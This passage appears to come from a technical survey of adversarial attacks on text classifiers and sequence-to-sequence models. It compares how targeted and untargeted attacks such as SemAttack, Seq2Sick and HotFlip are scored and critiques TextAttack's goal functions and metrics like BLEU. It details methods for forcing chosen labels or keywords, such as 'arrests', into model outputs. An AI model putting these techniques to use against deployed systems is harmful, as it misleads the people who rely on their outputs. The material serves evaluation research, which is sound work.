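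Counting inputs that already have the target label as successes could inflate an attack's reported success rate considerably. For example, a test set might have 1,000 news reports, with 250 under each of four labels, and Technology as the target. If the attack succeeds on 60% of the 750 reports from other sections, it has 450 successes. Adding the 250 technology reports brings the total to 700, which raises the reported rate to 70%.

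Even with skipping, the success rates for the two goals are averages over different sets of texts from the same dataset. Suppose the classifier labels 90% of those 1,000 reports correctly and spreads its errors evenly. The untargeted attack skips the 100 errors and attacks the other 900 reports. The targeted attack skips the 250 technology reports and another 25 that the classifier mislabeled as Technology. It attacks the remaining 725, including 50 to which the classifier gave a different wrong label.

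The TargetedStrict goal drops the second condition and is met only when the text's top label is the target. This suits an attacker who wants every text to get one label, whether or not that label is right. However, some successes will be corrections. If the target is Technology and the classifier has labeled a technology report as World, changing the prediction to Technology counts as a success.

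In *Experiments with adversarial attacks on text genres*, Lepekhin and Sharoff (2021) use "targeted" for attacks that correct a classifier's mistake. They trained classifiers with ten genre labels, such as News, Legal and Review. Their untargeted attacks altered correctly classified texts to get any wrong genre, and succeeded on about a third of the English texts and half of the Russian ones. Their targeted attacks altered misclassified texts to get the correct genre. Comparing the two success rates would not show whether a chosen wrong label is harder to reach, because the attacks started from different texts and only the untargeted attacks were meant to cause an error.

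According to TextAttack, TargetedBonus adds 1 to the score if the top label is the target. Since $p(t)$ can't exceed 1, every success then ranks above every failure. Without the bonus, if the target is Technology, a failure with 0.45 for Technology and 0.55 for World would outrank a success with 0.35 for Technology and less for each of the other labels. A search that checks only the highest-scoring candidate in each round would miss the success.

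### Rates for both goals on the same classifier

Wang and colleagues ran SemAttack with both goals on BERT classifiers. One task was predicting the star rating of a Yelp review, from one to five. A targeted attack succeeded only if the classifier predicted five stars for a one-star or two-star review, or one star for any other review. They tried three sources of replacements, separately and together. The last two columns of the table show the share of words changed.

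| Permitted changes | Untargeted success | Targeted success | Words changed, untargeted | Words changed, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 42.4% | 9.3% | 4.7% | 9.1% |
| WordNet synonyms | 84.6% | 69.3% | 6.7% | 13.9% |
| Words that BERT represents similarly in context | 91.3% | 79.7% | 4.7% | 11.1% |
| All three | 97.6% | 93.8% | 4.3% | 10.2% |

The gap in success rates between the two goals shrinks from 33 percentage points to four as the attacker gets more ways to change the text, partly because the untargeted rate has little room to rise above 91%. Even when the attacker had every option, the targeted goal required changing more than twice as many words as the untargeted one. If the attack had been limited to changing 5% of the words, the gap would probably have been much wider.

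The star ratings also make the untargeted goal easier. An untargeted attack succeeds if it changes a four-star prediction to five stars, while the targeted attack had to move the prediction across most of the scale. Even without an attack, BERT got only 70.6% of ratings exactly right.

The gap was larger on SNLI, although it has only three labels: entailment (one sentence follows from the other), contradiction and neither. The targeted attacks pushed entailments towards contradiction and everything else towards entailment. With all three sources of replacements, SemAttack succeeded in 92.6% of untargeted attacks, changing 15.6% of the words, and 72.6% of targeted ones, changing 20.0%. So having more labels doesn't by itself make a chosen label harder to reach. Text length may matter more, because SNLI's short sentences offer fewer words to change.

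HotFlip's success rate fell more when Wang and colleagues adapted it for targeted attacks. On the Yelp reviews, it dropped from 71.5% untargeted to 24.0% targeted. On a Chinese dataset of financial messages with 11 labels, it dropped from 95.2% to 0%.

Targeted attacks also transferred less well to another model, which can mislabel the same sentence but give a different wrong label. Wang and colleagues altered SNLI sentences to fool BERT, then tested them on DeBERTa, a stronger model. SemAttack's sentences produced a wrong label 83.0% of the time but the chosen label only 41.2% of the time. The rates were 83.2% and 57.1% for TextFooler, and 84.4% and 36.6% for BERT-Attack, which gets its replacement words from BERT.

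T3's success rates also drop sharply on transfer, but they are a poor test of the difference between the goals. T3 adds a sentence to the front of a review instead of swapping words in it, and it too aims for the opposite end of the five-star scale. Against BERT with white-box access, its targeted and untargeted success rates were 99.0% and 99.3%. For texts prepared on another model and then tried on BERT, the rates fell to 49.9% and 68.6%.

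T3's targeted and untargeted rates appear to come from the same altered texts, all written to reach the target label. The untargeted rate could not have been lower than the targeted one, and it doesn't measure how well a search for any wrong label would have done. It also equals 100% minus the model's accuracy after the attack, so it seems to include the 30% of reviews that BERT misclassified before the attack. In the same test, TextFooler, which could edit only the added sentence, had an untargeted rate of 31.8%, barely above that 30%. Its targeted rate of 4.2% is a better measure of its small effect.

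Yang and colleagues compared the goals on AG's News, a dataset with almost the same four labels as the worked example. Their attack, BU-SPOF, replaces up to 20 words or two-word phrases and uses only the classifier's probabilities. They attacked two convolutional networks, one taking words as input and the other characters, and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. For each classifier, they ran the attack on 1,000 texts and aimed at each label in turn.

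| Classifier | Any wrong label | World | Sports | Business | Science and technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word network | 93.4% | 95.6% | 91.1% | 93.8% | 93.4% |
| Character network | 91.5% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 81.0% | 96.1% |
| LSTM | 89.1% | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.0% | 88.8% |

Six of the 12 targeted rates are higher than the untargeted rate for the same classifier. The untargeted search may have missed successes because it ranked candidates by the fall in the correct label's probability, the score that is highest for C in the worked example. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because Yang and colleagues also changed the available replacements. To replace the name of a person, place or organization, the untargeted attack could use a common name that didn't occur in texts with the correct label. The targeted attack could use the most common name from texts with the target label, which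 is more likely to move the prediction toward that label.

It is also unclear whether the 1,000 texts for each target included some that already had that label. If a quarter of them did and counted as successes, the true rate for moving other texts to World on the character network would be about 55% instead of 66%. Counting texts that needed no changes would also lower the average number of changes. The targeted attacks on the LSTM did replace fewer words on average (4.6 to 5.4) than the untargeted one (5.7), but better replacement names could also have caused this. These results show that a targeted rate can exceed an untargeted one in practice, but they don't isolate the reason.

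### How the choice of target changes the rate

On the character network, the targeted success rate is 96.1% when the target is science and technology, 66.0% when it is World, and 77.3% on average over the four targets. Reporting only the science and technology attacks would make a chosen label look easier to reach than any wrong label. On the LSTM, it would hardly matter which target is reported, since all four rates are within 2.5 points of each other. The difficulty of a target therefore depends on the classifier as well as the label.

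The difficulty of a targeted attack also depends on the text's original class. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* reports attacks between four classes of newsgroup messages. At least 97.5% succeeded for every pair of classes, so the difference in difficulty shows in the share of words that had to change, which ranged from 5.3% to 33.9%. Moving messages from the first class to the second required changing 6.6% of the words, while the opposite direction required changing 25.7%.

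Evaluators can pick the target label at random for each text, or they can try every wrong label and count the result for the easiest or the hardest. Suppose there are three wrong labels and the attack reaches each on 80% of texts, independently of the others. The success rate is 80% with a random target, 99.2% if reaching any one of the three labels is enough, and 51.2% if the attack must reach all three. In practice, some texts are easier to attack whatever the target, which would bring the three rates closer together.

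The easiest-target rate is an untargeted rate, since it counts a text as a success if the attack reaches any wrong label. The hardest-target rate is more useful to a defender when one particular mistake, such as labeling a threat as harmless, would be much worse than the others. Neither rate measures how often an attacker succeeds with a single label chosen in advance.

Published evaluations choose target labels in very different ways. *To Transfer or Not to Transfer* describes an earlier attack on a classifier with many labels that used only 23 selected examples and gave each a random target. For SemAttack, Wang and colleagues targeted the opposite sentiment on Yelp, probably the hardest target for most reviews. On their Chinese datasets, they targeted "technology news" and "Bank" because these labels gave the highest success rates, and used a random label when a text already belonged to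 the target. SemAttack's targeted success rates of 92.1% and 98.0% on those datasets are therefore close to a best case, and comparing them with its 93.8% on Yelp would be misleading.

A way to vary the difficulty that takes less computation is to rank the labels by their probability on the original text. In the worked example, the nearest target is Sports at 0.20 and the farthest is Technology at 0.03. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of image classifiers, takes its targets from the second to the fifth label in this ranking. It notes that targeted examples usually lie farther from the original image than untargeted ones. The ranking shows how far behind a label starts, but not how much the permitted changes can raise its probability. Candidate B, for example, raised Technology from last place to second with one swap.

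Other recent work on images also finds large differences between target classes. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that some target classes need much larger changes than others to reach the same success rate. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) tests attacks on seven image classifiers with 100 classes. On average, the attacks succeeded 93.6% of the time when the target was "bicycle" and 40.5% when it was "road". The researchers suggest that classifiers recognize some classes by features such as color, which are hard for an attack to imitate. But "road" was a difficult target for only some of the classifiers. The success rate was 14.6% on a ResNet and 93.1% on a vision transformer.

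## Untargeted goals against sequence-to-sequence models: how damage to an output is measured

A translation can change and still be correct, whereas a classifier's label is always wrong once it changes from the correct label to another. For example, "the train leaves at noon" and "the train departs at noon" could both translate the same sentence. An attack that only has to make the output different can therefore succeed by changing one article, even if the translation is no worse. A model that picks its words partly at random may even give different outputs for the same input without any attack.

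Cheng and colleagues left this goal out of their Seq2Sick experiments because they considered it too easy. They reported that HotFlip met it 98.8% of the time for translation and 76.2% for summarisation by changing only one word of the input. An untargeted attack on text output therefore needs a stricter goal, preferably one based on how badly the output is damaged.

### Making the reference output less probable

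An attacker who can read a seq2seq model's word probabilities can take a reference output $y_1, \dots, y_M$ and look for an altered input $x'$ that makes it less likely. The obvious score is the cross-entropy from the classifier attacks, added up over the words:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{M} -\log p(y_t \mid x', y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each term assumes that the model has already written the earlier words of the reference. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, keep that assumption but use a different sum, with the dataset's translation as the reference:

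$$\sum_{t=1}^{M} \log\left(1 - p(y_t \mid x', y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

Here $1 - p$ is the probability that the model gets word $t$ wrong given the correct preceding words. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying these probabilities, so the score is highest when the model is likely to go wrong at every step. The attack uses HotFlip's gradient estimate to find the word swap that raises the score most.

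The two sums give the attacker reason to lower the probabilities of different words. Suppose the model gives one reference word a probability of 0.90 and another 0.10, and the attacker can lower only one.

| Change in one word's probability | Rise in cross-entropy | Rise in the score of Michel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.001 | 4.61 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 to 0.40 | 0.81 | 1.79 |

Cross-entropy rises more with the first change, although the model was unlikely to write that word anyway. The other score rises more with the second change, which could alter the translation. Lowering the reference word's logit raises cross-entropy at a rate of $1 - p$ and the other score at a rate of $p$. Cross-entropy therefore has almost no slope on the words the model is most confident in, which are the ones an attack has to replace.

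The score of Michel and colleagues can go wrong in the opposite way, because one word with a very high probability can outweigh all the others. If four words of a five-word reference have a probability of 0.01 and the fifth has 0.999, the score is about −6.9. If all five have a probability of 0.7, the score is −6.0, which counts as more damage even though every original word is still the model's most probable choice. Cross-entropy correctly ranks the first case as more damaged.

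Neither sum measures the text that the model generates. If the model generates a different first word from the reference, its later words depend on that word, but both sums are still computed as if it had followed the reference. A reference word can also lose probability to a synonym. If "leaves" falls from 0.8 to 0.3 because "departs" has risen to 0.6, both sums go up even though the translation is as good as before.

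There is also no natural threshold above which a loss counts as a success. The attacker can set one, or make a fixed number of swaps and measure the translation afterwards. Michel and colleagues measured the result with chrF, which compares sequences of characters. Their attack lowered the score by 24% to 27% when it could use any replacement word.

### Changing the word at every position

Seq2Sick's untargeted goal has a definite success test. Let $s_1, \dots, s_M$ be the words of the model's original output and $z_t^{(y)}$ the logit of word $y$ at position $t$ when the model processes the altered input. Cheng and colleagues minimize

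$$\sum_{t=1}^{M} \max\left\{-\epsilon,\; z_t^{(s_t)} - \max_{y \neq s_t} z_t^{(y)}\right\}$$

The second term in the braces is the original word's score minus the highest score of any other word. It is negative when a different word scores higher than the original. This is the margin that SemAttack uses against classifiers, with the sign reversed. The attack sums it over all positions.

The constant $\epsilon$ caps how much a word that has already changed can lower the total. Suppose an output has three words. One altered input gives leads of −9, 1 and 1, so only the first word has changed. A second gives −0.5 at all three positions, which meets the goal. Without the cap, the totals are −7 and −1.5, so the attack would select the first input, which fails. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the totals are 1.5 and −1.5, so it selects the second. According to Cheng and colleagues, a larger $\epsilon$ gives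 a higher success rate but takes more iterations.

Like SemAttack, Seq2Sick changes the vectors of the input words, penalizes the size of the changes and returns to real words after every step. Its penalty adds up the length of the change to each word's vector, which pushes most of the changes to exactly zero. A penalty on the squared size would spread small changes over almost every word, and many of those words would then turn into different ones. Another penalty keeps each vector near that of a real word.

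They tested it on a summariser and an English-to-German translator, both recurrent networks. The first three datasets in the table are news texts for summarisation.

| Dataset | Texts | Average input length | Success rate | Words changed | Share of the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword | 1,000 | 30.1 words | 86.0% | 2.17 | 7% |
| DUC2003 | 624 | 35.5 words | 85.2% | 2.90 | 8% |
| DUC2004 | 500 | 35.6 words | 84.2% | 2.50 | 7% |
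| Multi30k (translation) | 500 | 11.5 words | 89.4% | 3.5 | 30% |

The translation rate is the highest, but the attack changed nearly a third of each sentence to reach it. The BLEU scores reported with these results measure how similar the altered input is to the original input, not how much the output was damaged. The 0.828 on Gigaword therefore means that the attack changed little of the article.

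#### Why position matters

Cheng and colleagues describe the goal as an output that shares no words with the original, but their formula compares only words in the same position. One of their published successes changed the summary from "asia 's leaders are a man of the world" to "a vision for the world", although both contain "a", "the" and "world" at different positions.

This makes it possible to meet the goal by moving the words along. If the original translation is "a child plays in the water" and the new one is "now a child plays in the water", the comparison runs as follows:

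| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | a | child | plays | in | the | water |
| New | now | a | child | plays | in | the |

All six positions differ, so the attack succeeds even though the meaning is unchanged. "A child drowns in the water" is a far worse translation, but the attack fails because only one position differs.

This problem occurs in the published examples. In the translation example, the original output was "Ein Kind im Wasser" ("a child in the water"), and the new one begins "Kinder sind in der Wasser" ("children are in the water", with the wrong article), followed by a placeholder for an unknown word. The new output is a worse translation, but it still describes children in the water, and the plural came from a change to the input.

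In another example, a news report said that Slobodan Milosevic, the president of Yugoslavia, had ordered most of his army units back to their barracks and might well avoid a NATO attack. The summary changed from "milosevic orders army back to barracks" to "nato may not attack kosovo". The new summary has a different emphasis, but the original report supports it fairly well.

Even the "vision for the world" case is doubtful. The article was about a prime minister with a bold vision for his country, so the original summary was already nonsense and the new one is arguably closer to the article. These are only a few examples that the researchers chose to print, so we can't estimate a rate from them. But they show that the share of outputs with serious errors could be a good deal lower than 84% to 89%, which is the share whose words changed at every position.

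The all-or-nothing test can also miss damage. An attack that changes eight of the output's nine words counts as a failure, even if those eight include the subject and the verb.

#### How TextAttack counts the words

TextAttack computes the same goal from the output text alone. It compares the two texts up to the end of the shorter one, counts the positions where they differ, and divides by the length of the reference output. The attack succeeds when the result is exactly 1.

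Because the score is divided by the length of the reference, an output with fewer words than the reference can never succeed. "A vision for the world" has five words and differs from the original summary at all five positions. TextAttack splits the original into nine words, counting the "s" of "'s" as a word, so the score is 5/9, or 0.56. The NATO summary scores 5/6 for the same reason. Cheng and colleagues counted both as successes, but the library would count them as failures even if it compared them with the model's original summaries.

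An empty output scores 0, the same as an unchanged one, so a translator that stops producing any text appears undamaged. The word splitter is described as converting text to lower case, but its code doesn't do so. A translation that changed only by being put in capitals would therefore meet the goal.

These quirks affect the search as well as the final count, because the same fraction is used to score progress. Morris and colleagues pair this goal with a greedy search that first ranks the input words by importance. Suppose the reference is "now a child plays in the water", and the attacker ranks the input words by deleting each one in turn. If deleting the source word for "now" gives "a child plays in the water", every remaining word moves one place to the left and the score is 6/7, or 0.86. If deleting the source verb gives "now a child in the water", the score is 3/7, or 0.43. The search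 would rank the source word for "now" far above the verb and use its first queries to try synonyms for it. Those swaps would probably not move the other words, since a synonym of "now" still takes up a place in the sentence.

Aligning the two texts before comparing them would remove most of these errors. In the "now" example, it would match the six shared words and count one added word. It still would not distinguish a synonym from a mistake.

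### Lowering BLEU

BLEU allows words to move, because it looks for matching word sequences anywhere in the two texts. For a scored text of $c$ words and a reference of $r$ words, the usual sentence-level version is

$$\text{BLEU} = B\,(p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad B = \min\left(1,\; e^{1 - r/c}\right)$$

where $p_n$ is the share of the scored text's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference. The factor $B$ lowers the score of texts that are shorter than the reference. A score of 1 means the texts match and 0 means there is no overlap at some sequence length.

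*It's Morphin' Time!* (Tan et al., 2020) describes Morpheus, an attack that greedily replaces words in the input with other inflections of the same word, such as a different tense or number, to lower BLEU. TextAttack implements the aim of lowering BLEU as a goal function, with $1 - \text{BLEU}$ as the progress score. By default, the attack succeeds only when BLEU is within one ten-billionth of zero.

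In effect, the default success test requires only that the two texts have no four consecutive words in common, which is much weaker than requiring a complete mistranslation. The library computes BLEU without smoothing, using a standard function from NLTK, a Python toolkit for language processing. Because BLEU multiplies the four shares together, the whole score collapses when any of them is zero. If the texts share no four-word sequence, the function replaces the zero with the smallest ordinary number the computer can store, and the final score is around $10^{-77}$ or less.

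The next table shows the results of this test for four possible outputs, each compared with "a child plays in the water". The smoothed version uses one of several methods in NLTK and adds 0.1 to a match count of zero.

| New output | Positions changed | BLEU | Smoothed BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| now a child plays in the water | 6 of 6 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| a child is playing in the water | 4 of 6 | about 0 | 0.22 |
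| a child drowns in the water | 1 of 6 | about 0 | 0.25 |
| a child plays in the winter | 1 of 6 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

BLEU correctly scores the added "now" as a small change. But it counts "is playing", a good paraphrase, as a complete success for the attack, and it counts "winter" as a failure even though the word is an error. The result depends on the position of the changed word, because replacing the third word of six breaks every four-word sequence, while replacing the last leaves two intact.

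Smoothing removes the sudden fall to zero. *Source code for nltk.translate.bleu_score*, by Lee, Li and colleagues, includes an example translation with no three-word matches that scores 0 without smoothing and 0.037 with it. But smoothing doesn't make BLEU a better measure of meaning. In the table, the harmless paraphrase "is playing" still has a lower smoothed score than "drowns", so a search guided by smoothed BLEU would choose the paraphrase.

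The same success test is quite strict on long outputs. A 20-word translation contains 17 four-word sequences, and replacing one word breaks at most four of them, so the attack must replace at least five words to break them all. Replacing the 4th, 8th, 12th and 16th words lowers BLEU to 0.31, and also replacing the 20th lowers it to zero. A paraphrase that counts as a success in a short sentence may be far too small a change in a long one, so success rates are hard to compare across datasets with different sentence lengths.

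An attacker can choose a higher threshold, such as 0.3, but this doesn't prevent BLEU from collapsing on short sentences. A translation of three words or fewer contains no four-word sequence, so its BLEU is about zero even when it is identical to the reference.

TextAttack also reverses the usual order of the two texts when it calls NLTK, passing the model's output as the reference and the dataset's translation as the text to score. Whether the texts share a four-word sequence doesn't depend on their order, so the reversal doesn't affect the default success test, but it does change the scores computed along the way. For example, "now a child plays in the water" scores 0.85 in TextAttack's order and 0.81 in the usual one. The length factor $B$ normally lowers BLEU when the model's output is too short, but here it lowers BLEU when the output is too long. A search that favors low BLEU is therefore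 more likely to choose long translations.

Many of these problems come from applying BLEU to one sentence at a time. For a whole test set, Lee and colleagues add up the match counts from all sentences before computing the shares, so one sentence with no four-word match doesn't reduce the score to zero. A fall in BLEU over a test set and a success rate based on sentence BLEU are different measurements, even for the same attack.

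A search that chooses each swap because it lowers BLEU will find swaps that only reword the output as well as swaps that ruin it, so the final BLEU score will tend to exaggerate the damage. A measure that the search didn't use would be a fairer test.

### Increasing the edit distance

The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. It doesn't require splitting text into words, so it works for languages written without spaces. But it is an even poorer guide to meaning than BLEU. The four outputs in the table above have distances of 4, 6, 5 and 2. An attack that maximizes the distance would choose "is playing", a correct translation, over "drowns".

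The distance also has no upper limit and grows with the length of the text. Thirty edits would rewrite most of a short sentence but might change only a few words of a long summary. TextAttack leaves the target distance to the attacker. Without one, the goal is never complete, and the attack can report only the distance it reached. Dividing the distance by the length of the longer text would make a single threshold more meaningful across a dataset.

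A more serious problem with the library's version is the sign of its score. TextAttack's documentation describes the score as a number to maximize, but the code for this goal returns minus the distance, so the score falls as the output moves away from the reference.

This affects any search that relies on the documented direction of the score. TextAttack's greedy search starts with the words whose scores are highest. If deleting one word changes the output by 15 characters and deleting another changes it by 1, their scores are −15 and −1, so the search starts with the second word, even though it affects the output less. It would then favor replacements that barely change the output.

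The goal comes with the Bad Characters attack, which uses a different search method, differential evolution. Implementations of differential evolution often minimize a number, which may explain the sign, so the attack may work correctly. Anyone who combines the goal with another search should first check whether that search minimizes or maximizes the score.

### Which output serves as the reference

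Cheng and colleagues compare the new output with the model's own original output, while TextAttack's non-overlap, BLEU and edit-distance goals compare it with the text that the user supplies as the correct answer. For translation and summarisation in TextAttack, this text should be "the target string", which normally means the dataset's answer. This settles the earlier inconsistency in the library's descriptions, at least for the current code.

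The choice of comparison text can decide whether an attack succeeds. Suppose the model originally translates a sentence as "a child plays in the water", while the dataset's translation is "a kid is playing in water". The two differ at four of six positions, so the non-overlap score is 0.67 before the attack changes anything. If the attack changes the output to "one child plays in the pond", all six positions differ from the dataset's translation and the attack succeeds. Under Cheng and colleagues' rule, which compares the output with the model's original translation, only two of the six words have changed, so the attack fails.

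With the BLEU goal, TextAttack would probably skip this sentence by default, because the model's original translation already meets the goal. It shares no four-word sequence with the dataset's translation, so its BLEU score is about zero. With such sentences skipped, the success rate would cover only those where the model's wording happened to resemble the dataset's. If the user turns skipping off, the skipped sentences could count as successes that required no changes.

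A user can restore the original Seq2Sick comparison by running the model on each unaltered text and passing the model's output to the attack as the target string. Results from the library's default setup are not comparable with the 84% to 89% in the 2018 experiments. The search and victim models also differ, which alone would rule out a comparison.

Comparing the new output with the model's original output makes it easy to see whether the attack changed anything, but if the original was already bad, as with "asia 's leaders are a man of the world", changing it does little damage. The dataset's answer is usually a better standard of quality, but it is only one of many acceptable wordings.

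Michel and colleagues combine the two by scoring the translations from before and after the attack against the dataset's answer. If $s$ is any measure of similarity, $y$ the dataset's translation, $y_M$ the model's original one and $\hat{y}_M$ the one after the attack, the damage is

$$d = \max\left(0,\; \frac{s(y, y_M) - s(y, \hat{y}_M)}{s(y, y_M)}\right)$$

A fall from 50 to 30 gives a damage of 0.4, and so does a fall from 25 to 15. The relative fall makes it easier to compare languages. The models of Michel and colleagues started with a chrF of 57 to 60 for French to English but only 46 to 50 for Czech to English, so the same absolute fall would be a larger share of the Czech score. If the attack improves the translation, the damage is zero.

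This measure excludes differences that existed before the attack, but it depends on a sensible similarity score. With unsmoothed sentence BLEU, a good translation that shares no four-word sequence with the dataset's answer scores about zero before the attack. The score has almost no room to fall, so it may barely change even if the attack ruins the translation.

### Measures that allow for rewording

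BLEU treats "plays" and "playing" as two unrelated words. The chrF measure gives partial credit for them because they share the characters "play". It calculates what proportion of the new text's character sequences occur in the reference and what proportion of the reference's occur in the new text, then combines the two, giving more weight to the second. It doesn't require a dictionary or grammar, so it can be used for almost any language. Michel and colleagues found that it matched human judgments better than BLEU did. But chrF counts a swap between "child" and "kid" as a large change, because their spellings have very little in common.

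METEOR, another measure they tested, matches word stems and synonyms, so it can count "child" and "kid" as equivalent. Synonym matching works only in languages that have the necessary word lists.

Researchers now often evaluate translations with learned metrics, which are neural networks trained to predict how people would rate a translation. COMET, a widely used example, takes the source sentence, the new translation and a reference translation. Unlike a count of shared words, a learned metric can learn that "is playing" is harmless and "drowns" is not.

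An attack could scale such a rating to between 0 and 1 and use one minus the result as its progress score. The attacker would have to give the metric the original source sentence, because a faithful translation of the altered one might otherwise get a high rating. The main risk is that, because the metric is itself a neural network, a search that tries thousands of candidates may find good translations that the metric wrongly rates as bad. A sensible precaution would be to search with one metric and evaluate the results with a different one, along with some human ratings.

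### Moving the translation into another class

An attacker can also avoid measuring similarity by running a classifier on the translation. Sadrizadeh and colleagues did this in their classification-guided attack. If $M$ is the translator and $C$ the classifier, the success test is

$$C(M(x')) \neq C(M(x))$$

where $x$ is the original input. With a sentiment classifier, for example, the attack might have to change the translation of a hotel review from positive to negative. The translator is still the victim model, and the classifier is part of the goal function.

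This rules out most of the empty successes described above, because adding "now" to a sentence, replacing "plays" with "is playing" or changing an article rarely turns a positive review into a negative one. The attack can also use the classifier's probabilities for the translation to guide its search, with the same probability and margin scores as a direct attack on a classifier.

However, the classifier can detect only the differences it was trained to detect. If "take one tablet a day" in a medical leaflet is translated as "take nine", a topic classifier will label both texts as medicine, and the attack will count this as a failure and keep searching. The user therefore has to choose classes that match the harm, and for many kinds of harm nobody has built a suitable classifier in the target language.

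The test is also unreliable near the boundary between classes. A lukewarm review might have a 52% probability of being positive, and a change from "quite pleasant" to "fairly pleasant" in the translation could lower it to 49%. The attack would then meet its goal without really damaging the translation. Requiring the new class to have a high probability, such as 90%, would exclude such cases.

A high threshold won't help if the attack has fooled the classifier instead of the translator. The search looks for any altered input that changes the final label, which can include one that is translated accurately but in words the classifier mislabels. This is an ordinary adversarial attack on the classifier, carried out through the translator. A second classifier with different training would catch some of these cases, and bilingual readers would catch more.

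## Targeted goals against sequence-to-sequence models: forcing or removing chosen words

In 2017 Facebook's translation system turned an Arabic phrase meaning "good morning" into "attack them", which led to a wrongful arrest. An untargeted goal scores this error no higher than harmless nonsense. An attacker who wants a particular error needs a goal that specifies the words involved.

Such goals differ in how much of the output they fix. Suppose a translator's original output is "do not open the valve".

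| Goal | Example | Condition on the new output |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a word | "not" disappears | The word is missing from every position |
| Replace a word | "open" becomes "close" | The new word stands where the old one stood |
| Add keywords | "fire" and "today" appear | Each keyword stands at some position |
| Produce a whole sentence | "the pool closes at noon" | Every position holds the chosen word |

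### Removing or replacing one word

Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, tested the first two goals on models that translated French, German and Czech talks into English. The models processed the input character by character and output whole words. They call removal a "controlled" attack and replacement a "targeted" one, although both attacks are aimed at a particular word.

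Let $J(x', w)$ be the cross-entropy of word $w$ at the position under attack. The two attacks solve

$$\text{remove } w:\; \max_{x'} J(x', w) \qquad\quad \text{replace } w \text{ with } w':\; \min_{x'} J(x', w')$$

The second formula doesn't mention the old word. A position holds only one word, so the new one pushes the old one out.

Both losses ignore the rest of the sentence, so an attack could reach either goal by turning the whole translation into gibberish. To rule this out, Ebrahimi and colleagues compared each result with a perfect attack, which changes the chosen word and nothing else. If $T$ is the model's original translation, $T_{adv}$ the one after the attack and $T_p$ the perfect result, they required

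$$\frac{\text{BLEU}(T, T_{adv})}{\text{BLEU}(T, T_p)} \geq \alpha$$

The division corrects for the fall in BLEU that even a perfect attack causes. For example, changing the fifth word of nine lowers BLEU to 0.60. But the ratio alone can't show whether an attack succeeded. If the attack changes nothing, BLEU is 1 and the ratio is about 1.7, so a separate check has to confirm that the word is gone.

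The attack used HotFlip's gradient estimate to choose between four edits: substituting, inserting or deleting a character, and swapping two neighboring characters. An edited word could not be another word in the model's vocabulary. Otherwise the attack could turn the German "nacht" (night) into "nackt" (naked), and a translation containing "nude" would be correct.

To remove a word, the white-box attack changed 1.5 to 1.9 characters on average, depending on the language, while random edits needed 5.3 to 7.7. These averages include every case where the word disappeared, even if the rest of the translation became much worse. The white-box attack also used a fifth to a quarter as many queries as random editing.

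Gradients made much less difference to an untargeted attack that edited every word once. Inserting characters chosen with gradients lowered BLEU on French to 4.7, while random insertions lowered it to 4.9. Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that researchers should compare attackers on specific goals, since almost any damage to the input ruined these translations.

Replacement was much harder. The models had output vocabularies of 49,000 to 69,000 words, most of which have almost no probability at a given position. The researchers therefore picked the new word by its rank in the model's original distribution. Aiming for the 100th most likely word succeeded less than a tenth as often as aiming for the second. In one successful attack using the second-ranked word, "feminist" became "ruin" and the rest of the sentence stayed the same. Replacing "competition" with the 100th-ranked word, "throwaway",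 took many more edits and changed the neighboring words.

### Making keywords appear anywhere

Seq2Sick's keyword goal is met when every word on the attacker's list appears in the output, in any position. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a German translation about a policeman helping protesters, where changing "hilft" (helps) to "verhaftet" (arrests) would reverse the meaning.

Their loss, which the attack minimizes, has three layers. The innermost one measures how far keyword $k$ is from being the top word at position $t$:

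$$h_t(k) = \max\left\{-\epsilon,\; \max_{y \neq k} z_t^{(y)} - z_t^{(k)}\right\}$$

This is the capped margin again, here positive while some other word has a higher logit than the keyword. The next layer takes the minimum over positions, because the keyword has to win only once, and the attack works on the position where it is closest. The outer layer adds up the keywords, because all of them have to appear:

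$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{|K|} \min_{t}\, h_t(k_i)$$

The problem arises when two keywords are closest at the same position. The example below uses invented logits for a three-word summary, with the keywords "police" and "arrest" and a cap of $\epsilon = 0.5$.

| Position | Best other word | "police" | "arrest" | Gap for "police" | Gap for "arrest" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
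| 2 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.8 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

"Police" already has the highest logit at position 2, and "arrest" is second, 0.2 lower. Both keywords' loss terms reach their minimum at that position, so the total loss is −0.2 + 0.2 = 0. Raising the logit of "arrest" by 0.1 lowers its own term by 0.1 and raises the term for "police" by the same amount. The gradients cancel, and the attack stalls with only "police" in place. Position 3, where "arrest" could go, doesn't enter the loss.

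Cheng and colleagues call this a keyword collision and solve it with a mask. If the top word at a position is one of the keywords, the mask replaces the value there with infinity, so the minimum must come from another position. In the example, the mask blocks position 2. The smallest gap for "arrest" is now 1.5, at position 3, so the attack starts to raise "arrest" there.

The printed formula is flawed because its sum still includes every keyword, even "police". With position 2 blocked, the smallest gap for "police" is 2.0, also at position 3. The loss is therefore 3.5, and part of its gradient pushes a second "police" into position 3, where "arrest" should go. If "arrest" still becomes the top-scoring word there and the logits at position 1 stay the same, the loss rises to 4.0 + 3.0 = 7.0, even though the attack has just succeeded.

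The accompanying text says the mask helps place the "remaining keywords", which suggests that a keyword should leave the sum once it has appeared. In the example, the loss is then 1.5, all of it from "arrest". If a later edit displaces "police", the mask on position 2 lifts and the term for "police" returns. The formula doesn't include this rule, so an implementation based on the formula alone would need to add it.

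Cheng and colleagues chose keywords at random, leaving out common words such as "the". These are the results for Gigaword news summaries and English-to-German translation.

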